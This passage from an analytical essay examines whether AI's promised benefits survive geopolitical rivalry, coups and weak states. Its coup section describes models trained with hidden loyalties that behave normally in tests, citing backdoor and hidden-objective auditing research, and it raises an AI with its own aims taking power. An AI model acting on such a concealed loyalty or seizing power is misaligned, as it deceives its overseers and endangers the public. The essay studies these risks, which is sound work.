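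The wartime agency also worked on suitable problems. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, Gross and Sampat (2023) describe the problems of a crisis as specific, new, urgent and mostly applied. Malaria was such a problem. It made large numbers of soldiers ill in the Pacific, and Japan had captured the Javanese plantations that supplied most of the world's quinine, the standard treatment. Dementia is different, because scientists still don't fully understand its causes and few soldiers have it.

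The evidence also comes from a country that won the war with its factories and universities intact. It leaves out the laboratories that Europe and Asia lost, and the research that scientists postponed on civilian diseases. It supports the narrower claim that a rich country far from the fighting can make rapid progress on its soldiers' medical problems.

### The entente strategy, step by step

Amodei's main proposal for dealing with rival powers is the entente strategy, named after the title of a then forthcoming paper from RAND. Amodei outlined it in 2024 and added details in June 2026. It proceeds roughly as follows:

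1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI. Its members share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to their adversaries.
2. The coalition builds bigger AI systems quickly to gain a clear lead, even if the lead is only temporary.
3. It uses the lead to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. Members defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence.
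4. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
5. It isolates its worst adversaries until they are better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.
6. If all goes well, the democracies make their lead permanent. Amodei calls this an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left.

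The strategy uses the benefits of AI to persuade governments to join the coalition, which affects who receives those benefits. In June Amodei wrote that the coalition should keep making membership more attractive and staying outside less attractive. He wants to deny adversaries chips but doesn't propose to deny anyone medicine. Still, the offer can persuade a government only if countries that refuse it get less, so some patients would wait longer for medicine because of their government's decision. A poor country that trades with both China and the United States might have to choose a side before it got the full benefits.

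Amodei softened the terms in June. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. The standards also matter inside the coalition, because a government could turn its military AI on its own citizens.

The most dangerous period comes while the lead in AI is growing. Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to act before they fall that far behind.

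### Would a rival wait?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a rival would not wait if another country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Rivals would fear that the country might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or that it might keep control and use the system to dominate them.

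Nuclear weapons might not protect the rivals. For example, AI could make it possible to find the submarines that carry a country's nuclear missiles, or to shoot down the missiles after launch. A country that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while it still has one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project, and describe how the attacks could escalate. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the AI's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants might follow, then missile strikes on data centres or a wider conflict. Burying the data centres would take up to five times as long as building ordinary ones, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would not keep out hackers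 or disloyal staff.

They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and could be stable if both sides manage it carefully.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly argue against the proposal that the United States should build superintelligence in a secret desert compound, like a new Manhattan Project. Satellites could easily see the compound, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. The entente strategy is less provocative because it involves many countries and offers rivals something in return for giving up. But it aims at the same kind of advantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues think no superpower will accept a rival having it. A rival would also have to trust the coalition to keep sharing the benefits when nobody could force it to.

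History only partly supports their prediction, because a rival may hesitate to attack and an attack may fail. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives examples of sabotage, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite those attacks.

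MAIM could also be less stable than its proponents hope. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage what the other is building. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may make the leading projects very hard to hack or infiltrate. Missiles would then be the only threat left, so a country that wanted to stop a rival would have to start a war or do nothing.

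Even a successful standoff would delay some of the benefits of AI, because it would keep the peace by discouraging both sides from building the most powerful systems. These may include the systems that Amodei's medical forecast assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services, so that the everyday services can continue. A hospital chatbot is easy enough to classify, but a data centre in which millions of AI geniuses study biology could switch them to weapons research overnight, and a rival would know that. The distinction may also stop mattering once a war has started. The Amazon data centres that Iran hit in March supported banks and payment systems.

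### A race nobody wins

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, thinks the entente strategy would fail even if no rival interfered. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a direct reply to Amodei, he calls the race to build human-level AI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either succeeds, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

He claims that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to get ahead. He also claims that researchers are much closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right on both, the winner will probably lose control of its AI, and the machines will overthrow the winner's government along with everyone else's.

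Tegmark instead wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve particular goals. It would have to meet national safety standards, as medicines and aircraft do. Developers of more general systems would have to wait until they could show, with numbers, that the risk of losing control was extremely small. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards independently, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

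If Tegmark is right about tool AI, the medical promises depend much less on winning the race. As an example of such a tool, he cites AI that predicts protein shapes, which had just earned its developers a Nobel Prize. But Amodei's tenfold acceleration relies on systems that plan and carry out research themselves. Tool AI would probably produce fewer cures in the first decade, and Tegmark is willing to wait another "couple of decades" for the more general kind. That seems reasonable if the race is likely to end in disaster, but if it isn't, many people could die because of the delay.

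The attack on Hugging Face has given his second claim some support. Amodei, who had earlier wanted democracies to scale quickly, now describes building AI too fast as reckless. But he also wants the United States to keep its lead, and he may not be able to have both. If China continues at full speed, a slowdown that delays American companies by two years would eliminate a two-year lead.

Tegmark's first claim is harder to test. China has economic and military reasons to build powerful AI whatever the West does, so a Western slowdown might not change its plans much. His proposal depends on China's leaders also believing they could not control such AI.

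### If democracies stood aside

Defenders of the entente strategy reply that conceding the lead to autocracies would be worse. In 2024 Amodei wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". In September 2026 he argued that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. A dictatorship with powerful AI could watch every citizen constantly and might never fall. Its people would receive new medicines only if their rulers wanted them to. A secure democratic lead might also prevent a war, since weaker states seldom attack much stronger ones.

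Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a voluntary halt would fail. Companies or governments are supposed to stop when an AI shows dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armies want those same abilities. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

These are good arguments against one country stopping alone, but they are weaker against Tegmark, who wants both countries to accept limits, and against MAIM, under which neither gains a decisive lead. A commenter on Tegmark's essay wrote that the winning move is "agreement", which is quite different from refusing to play.

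Another reader saw that much of the dispute depends on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than a permanent dictatorship. The reader, a stranger to Amodei, guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with these estimates could reasonably support the race, while someone who reversed them would probably side with Tegmark.

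The comparison leaves out the possibility that the race leads to war before anyone wins it. In that case the world could lose chips, data centres and years of medical progress without settling whether democracies or autocracies lead in AI. Amodei doesn't estimate this risk, but a full assessment of the entente strategy would have to include it.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

By late 2026 the United States and China were competing over AI while beginning to discuss its risks. The United States restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China, and President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

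Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, nevertheless agreed on a new dialogue when they met at the White House in September. The American side called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) says the dialogue is about the technology's risks and benefits. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

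The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more details in a speech on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But he warned that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and described America's economic aim as reducing its risks without cutting ties.

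The incident channel could help prevent an accidental war. Suppose a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might mistake this for American sabotage and retaliate. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if Chinese officials believed it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, for a similar reason. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to make clear in advance how they would respond to different kinds of attack, so that neither misreads the other.

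The channel would do much less to prevent a deliberate war. The plans Bessent described would not settle the status of Taiwan or limit how much AI either country gives its armed forces. They also included no arrangement for keeping medicines and research data moving between the two countries if they fought.

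## Coups and who receives the benefits

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI in place of the people whose cooperation was once needed. Such a coup could leave every laboratory and data centre undamaged, but whoever took power would decide who receives the promised benefits of AI.

### Soldiers who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

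Refusals like this are one reason coups often fail. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded. A plotter needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse, warn somebody or change sides.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a protection against coups, even in established democracies. A plotter would no longer have to win over the army if machines could do its work. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviews Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, and begins with how people stage coups without AI. Most of the steps would be the same with AI, but fewer people would have to agree.

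### Three routes to a coup

The simplest route to a coup is for a head of government to fill the army and the civil service with AI that obeys him personally. He could do this gradually and without announcing a reason, because there are already ordinary reasons to automate. Drones save soldiers' lives, software is cheaper than clerks, and a rival country may be automating too. Each replacement can be sensible, but it also removes someone who could have refused an illegal order.

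Davidson and his co-authors want governments to require that such systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and they want several people to share control of military AI. Many armies already require soldiers to disobey clearly criminal orders and can still fight, which weakens the objection that no general will want a weapon that might refuse to fire mid-battle. A harder problem is that the law is often disputed during a coup. If the president and the highest court each claim to be acting legally, an AI that follows the law has to choose between them, and whoever wrote its instructions may have made that choice in advance.

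A second possibility is that the head of an AI company, or a few engineers, give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally in every test but serve them during a coup. If armies and ministries bought the model, the plotters would control those institutions without having commanded anyone. A model that helps to build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

Experiments suggest that this is technically possible in a simple form. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Auditors can sometimes find such secrets, though. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim, and three discovered it. The team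 that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

The proposed safeguards are to give outside auditors deep access to the models, require companies to record who changes them, and have governments buy from several independent suppliers so that one corrupted model can't control everything. Buying from several suppliers helps less if they train on each other's output or build on the same underlying model.

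The remaining route to a coup is exclusive access to the best AI. A small group inside a company or a government might have systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and could use them to gain power step by step before anybody understood what was happening. The country of AI geniuses that Amodei imagines would provide this advantage if only a few people gave it orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that companies share their strongest capabilities with several outside parties, monitor how their own staff use those capabilities and tell the public what their systems can do.

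This conflicts with the safeguards against biological weapons, which work by letting fewer people use the most dangerous capabilities. A company could partly meet both aims by giving a model to parliament, the courts and a few rival institutions, but not to everyone. It would then have to decide whom to trust, and a government planning a coup would probably expect to be given access.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to keep it under control during the coup. If the AI has aims of its own, it could take power for itself. This gives a careful plotter a reason not to try, but a reckless one who tried anyway would put everyone else at risk too.

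Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on machines that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials. Software can already write reports and fly drones, but holding a city also requires people or robots on the ground. The argument is therefore strongest as a warning about what happens as governments replace more of their staff with machines. It doesn't establish how likely a coup is in any given year.

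### Amodei's ranking

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power, in order of severity. The table's last column adds what might restrain each.

| Actor | Amodei's reason | Possible restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party | It combines strong AI, autocratic rule and existing high-tech surveillance | A shortage of the best chips, since few institutions inside China can oppose it |
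| Democracies that are strong in AI | So few people are needed to operate AI tools that a government could get around the usual safeguards | Courts, elections, and officials who refuse |
| Other autocracies with large data centres | They could seize the computers on their territory | They don't develop leading models themselves |
| AI companies | They control the models and data centres, and can influence many millions of users | They have no army and no legal authority |

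His worry about democracies is essentially the mechanism that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. The Decoder highlights his main concern about autonomous weapons, that there could be too few "fingers on the button". If a drone army needs only a few operators, few people are in a position to refuse an order.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to placing China at the top, arguing that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and that what matters to outsiders is whether the country is aggressive. By that test, a Chinese government that used AI only to control its own people would be no threat to Americans. This is a fair criticism of a ranking meant to justify an arms race. But any account of who will receive the benefits of AI has to include the more than a billion people who live in China.

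Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among those who might use AI to seize power, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one. He suggests that they promise publicly not to stockpile military equipment, not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to manipulate public opinion with their products. Company insiders are best placed to use hidden loyalties and exclusive access, which is a reason to rank the companies higher. But unlike a president, who already commands a state, a company would still have to defeat one or win it over. In June Amodei also named the balance of power as one of five policy areas that need rethinking because of AI.

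### What a new ruler would keep

Somebody who seized power would have good personal reasons to keep medical research going, since he could get cancer too, and economic growth would give him more to spend. Whether a benefit exists, who has access to it, and whether people may use it as they wish are therefore separate questions. The table applies them to some of the benefits that Amodei promises, assuming a ruler who cares mainly about himself.

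| Benefit | Would he want it to exist? | Who would have access? | Could people use it freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cancer drug | Yes, he might need it | His family and supporters, and perhaps everyone if it is cheap | Yes, once they have it |
| A vaccine | Yes | Probably most people, because their infections could reach him | Mostly, though he could make it compulsory |
| Economic growth | Yes | Those whose work or support he needs | Only until he decides to take their property |
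| An AI adviser for every citizen | For technical questions | Possibly everyone | No, it could censor answers and report the questions |
| More impartial courts | No | Nobody | No |

Of the benefits promised from AI, the medical ones would survive a coup best, and the political ones would hardly survive at all. Mental health falls somewhere in between, because a treatment for depression would help people under any government, but the knowledge of the brain behind it might also help a ruler make them obedient.

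Access to benefits can become a means of control. Reuters reported in 2018 that Venezuela's government used an electronic identity card, the *carnet de la patria*, to distribute subsidised food and other services, and that the card's database could record whether a cardholder had voted. AI would make such a system cheaper and more precise, so a ruler could offer a cure to every loyal citizen while withholding it from one critic's daughter.

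### Why rulers share

Selectorate theory tries to explain when rulers provide things that benefit everybody. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy the winning coalition is a large share of the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers.

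A ruler can reward his coalition with private goods, such as money, or with public goods, such as clean water, which everyone else enjoys too. Suppose a health programme costs C and is worth v to each person, and that the coalition has W members. If the ruler paid out the same money privately, each member would get C/W. The coalition therefore prefers the health programme when

v > C/W, or W > C/v.

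Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and is worth $200 to each person. A ruler's coalition would prefer the programme to splitting the money only if it has more than 5 million members. A coalition of a thousand officers would rather take $1 million each. A ruler who depends on more than 5 million people has reason to fund the programme, even if he is no kinder, because bribing each of them with $200 would cost more.

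AI changes both sides of the inequality. It could make the programme much cheaper, which favours the public, but it also shrinks the coalition if machines replace the officers and officials. For a coalition of a thousand to prefer the programme, its cost would have to fall from $1 billion to less than $200,000, a 5,000-fold reduction. Software might become that cheap, but a programme that includes nurses, buildings and refrigerated trucks almost certainly won't.

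The theory has weaknesses. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the book's statistical support disappeared when they controlled for democracy in the standard way. Rulers also act out of pride, religion or real concern. A dictator who no longer fears anyone might be generous because he would give up little by it, though his subjects would then depend on his character and his successor's.

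In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion from economics by comparing future income from AI to income from oil. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to pay for schools and clinics, because educated and healthy people earn more and pay more tax. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages. If AI did most of the work, government revenue would come from whoever owned it, and neither the government nor employers would gain much by investing in ordinary people. Drago and Laine want governments and companies to prevent AI catastrophes without concentrating control of AI, to spread tools that make people more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions before workers lose their bargaining power.

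The evidence about oil is mixed. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that since 1980 oil-producing states had been about 50 percent more likely than others to be autocracies. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for resource income to cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free healthcare without depending on them for taxes, though they are less generous to the foreign workers who make up much of the population.

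Norway's case is encouraging for the United States and other democracies that lead in AI, because Norway had good institutions before it had oil money. But the comparison fails in an important way, because even the richest oil rulers still depend on human soldiers. A government with both AI income and AI soldiers wouldn't need human troops or taxpayers.

### Growth and health under different governments

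Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson found in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raised a country's income per person by about 20 percent over the following 25 years, apparently through more investment, schooling and healthcare. Countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, and any recovery can then be mistaken for an effect of democracy. To avoid this error, the economists compared countries with similar recent growth, some of which became democratic and some of which didn't.

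This amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is substantial but much smaller than the differences in growth between autocracies. China's economy has grown by roughly 9 percent a year since 1978, a rate that makes an economy more than eight times as large in 25 years. South Korea grew about as fast under Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup in 1961. In Zaire, income per person fell by more than half between the mid-1970s and the overthrow of its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, in 1997.

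In the most relevant study on health, *The Relationships between Democratic Experience, Adult Health, and Cause-Specific Mortality* (2019), Thomas Bollyky and colleagues examined 170 countries. Ten years after a country became democratic, its life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, averaged about 3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Democratic experience explained about 22 percent of the variation over time in a country's deaths from heart disease and strokes, more than income did. The study is observational, so something else could have improved both government and health.

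Democracy seems to matter most for long-term conditions such as heart disease, which require clinics that see the same patients for decades. It matters less for several infectious diseases, perhaps because foreign donors pay for much of the treatment under any kind of government. This fits the earlier point that a single-dose vaccine is easier to deliver than continuing care. Many of the diseases Amodei hopes to cure, including cancer and Alzheimer's, are closer to heart disease in needing continuing care, unless the cure is a single dose.

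Autocracies have had great successes in health as well. Life expectancy in China rose by about 20 years under Mao Zedong, largely through vaccination, clean water and village health workers. But his policies caused the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people. An average doesn't show this variation. Someone who can't choose the ruler might reasonably prefer a government with a slightly lower average and no chance of such a famine.

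In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei takes East Asian growth as his model for what AI economic advisers could achieve in poor countries. Japan was a democracy during its fastest growth, but South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships for most of theirs, and Singapore has had the same ruling party since 1959. His economic forecast therefore doesn't strictly require democracy, though he hopes for it in the next section of the essay.

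A ruler who seized power with AI would not necessarily produce an East Asian miracle. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by exporting what their workers made, so their rulers needed a healthy and educated workforce. Both also faced hostile communist neighbours and could not risk having a population that might welcome an invasion. Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu argue in *Making Autocracy Work* (2008) that autocracies succeed when the people around the ruler can remove him for governing badly without losing their own positions. A ruler with AI soldiers would face none of these pressures. Nobody could make him follow the excellent advice AI could give him, though he might still choose good policies.

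### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested who decides what a military AI may do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibited uses would be useful in a coup, since surveillance can identify opponents and autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on them.

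In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on killing without human control. Amodei told officials that AI allows kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He said military decisions belong to the government and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

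The Pentagon maintained that a supplier has no right to limit what the armed forces may lawfully do. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other companies had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

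Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC, the armed forces kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude only days before he declared the company a danger. She found that the government could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

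On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the declaration under the other law, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing work the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

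The courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Judge Lin treated the two restrictions as purely contractual, because Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude or enforce its terms by technical means. The appeals court focused on the model's training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those refusals.

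The case was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it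 in defence work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms also rule out weapons development and software for managing a battlefield, according to Freedom Bunker. His account of the disagreement goes well beyond the two restrictions that Judge Lin described as the remaining dispute.

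Neither Anthropic nor the law has set a firm limit. Anthropic's restrictions relied on promises that it could not check, from a customer that could leave. The Decoder mentions critics who doubt Anthropic's role as a guardian because of its own Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, and its partnership with the data company Palantir. Permitting "all lawful uses" offers little protection where no law restricts the technology. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. It requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

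The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and an army that needs a company's permission to act gives that company some power over the state. The majority's fear that Anthropic might quietly change Claude is a mild version of the fear of hidden loyalties. But the restrictions in this case were written in a contract that both sides could read, whereas a hidden loyalty works only if the customer doesn't know about it.

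Congress could settle the question by writing both limits into law. They would then apply to every supplier and wouldn't depend on Amodei's judgement or Hegseth's. Until it does, the September ruling makes it riskier for companies to offer one safeguard against coups, which is training models to refuse certain orders. A developer that does this and tells the government so may lose its defence business to one that doesn't.

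## Failing governments and the delivery of benefits

A failing government may be unable to deliver a medicine even when it wants to, whereas a dictator might withhold it from people he dislikes. The government may lack money for nurses, control of the roads, or the trust of the families it is trying to help. This lack of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is directly relevant to two forecasts in *Machines of Loving Grace*: about half of AI's health benefits reaching the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and the "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth.

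Amodei acknowledges the problem. He describes corruption as a vicious cycle in which corruption worsens poverty and poverty breeds more corruption, and he asks readers to remember throughout that success is not guaranteed. He also says the health figure will require "a huge effort in global health, philanthropy, political advocacy" and more. But he gives a single figure for all the poorest countries, with no lower one for those whose governments barely function.

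### Half the benefits in ten years

It isn't clear what "maybe 50%" means. It could mean that half of the new treatments reach everybody, or that all of them reach half of the people. Either would be fast by past standards. Doctors began using effective combinations of HIV drugs in 1996, and it took about 20 years for treatment to reach half of the people living with HIV. Even that required two large international programmes, which paid for much of the treatment in Africa. COVID vaccines reached people faster, but *The Failure of COVAX* (2024) documents how late they became available to developing countries through COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them.

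The record of childhood vaccination is more encouraging. The epidemiologist Seth Berkley points out in Live Science's *This is a completely different level of anti-vaccine engagement* that 50 years ago fewer than 5 percent of people had received even one dose of any vaccine. Vaccines are now the most widely distributed health intervention in the world. This supports Amodei's view that medicines generally get used once they exist, though reaching that point took decades of work by governments and donors.

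The people he most wants to reach often live where such work is hardest. In 2025 the World Bank counted 421 million people in extreme poverty in countries with armed conflict or fragile institutions, more than in the rest of the world.

### Growth with a war in the middle

Ten years of 20 percent growth would turn an income of $2,000 per person into about $12,400. Amodei notes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to roughly China's current level. Now suppose that in two of the ten years a war makes income fall by 5 percent instead. The result is

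$2,000 × 1.2⁸ × 0.95² ≈ $7,800.

The country loses more than a third of its expected income, but if 20 percent growth resumes immediately, it reaches $12,400 only about two and a half years late. Population growth has an effect of similar size. If the 20 percent is growth in total output and the population grows by 2.5 percent a year, income per person reaches only about $9,700 after ten peaceful years.

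Measured losses from civil wars vary widely. In *On the Economic Consequences of Civil War* (1999), Paul Collier estimated that income per person grows about 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly during a civil war than it would have in peace. Two such years would reduce the $12,400 only to about $11,900. In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena found that output fell by about 6 percent when a civil war started. Countries regained half of this within four years but were still about 3 percent behind after a decade.

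Stefano Costalli, Luigi Moretti and Costantino Pischedda found larger losses in *The Economic Costs of Civil War* (2017). For each of 20 countries at war, they combined data from similar peaceful countries to estimate what income per person would have been without the war. Actual income per person during the war was on average 17.5 percent lower than that estimate.

These averages suggest that the example of two 5 percent falls is too pessimistic for a typical civil war. Colombia's economy grew through decades of fighting, much of it in remote areas, while Syria's shrank by more than half between 2010 and 2021. The averages also come from countries that would otherwise have grown by a few percent a year. A country growing at 20 percent could lose more growth, because a war can interrupt both the good economic decisions and the imported technology behind it. Civil wars also tend to recur.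 The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* reported that 90 percent of the civil wars of the previous decade began in countries that had already had one within 30 years.

Poor countries might miss the 20 percent without any war. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at the American philanthropic funder, models what happens if they merely adopt AI late. Employers replace a worker when a machine becomes cheaper, which happens later where wages are low and borrowing is expensive. If machines halve in cost every h years, and a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is c times less favourable than a rich country's, its delay is

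D = h × log₂(c).

With a halving time of three years and a ratio ten times worse, the delay is about ten years. In the post's central scenario, rich economies automate fully over 15 years. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The estimate depends on the strong assumption that robots can do nearly all physical work. At the other extreme, the post mentions an International Monetary Fund scenario in which wide use of AI adds a total of about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years, whereas Amodei's dream scenario adds more than 500 percent.

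Amodei expects better health to speed up economic growth, which is plausible for diseases such as malaria that keep adults from working. But *Health Without Wealth*, a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, warns that many developing countries aren't investing enough in schools, jobs and adult healthcare for the children who now survive. In an interview summarised in *What happens to developing countries in an AI driven world*, Amodei suggests building data centres and drug companies in Africa. These projects would bring some of the growth directly, but investors would want reliable electricity and courts that enforce contracts.

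### Why polio is still here

Amodei is most optimistic about distributing health interventions, partly because campaigns have nearly eradicated polio, with fewer than 100 cases a year. In 1988, polio paralysed more than 350,000 children across 125 countries, according to *Progress Toward Polio Eradication* (Bigouette, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021). But polio has still not been eradicated, although Jonas Salk announced his successful vaccine in 1953, as Harris (2026) notes on a Rotary club's website.

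The table shows confirmed cases of wild polio. The figures up to 2025 come mainly from two WHO updates, *Polio Global update 08Jul2026* (2026) and *Polio Global update 04Feb2026* (2026), and from world totals republished by Harris and Tucson Rotary (2025).

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 12 | 33 |
| 2019 | 29 | 147 | 176 |
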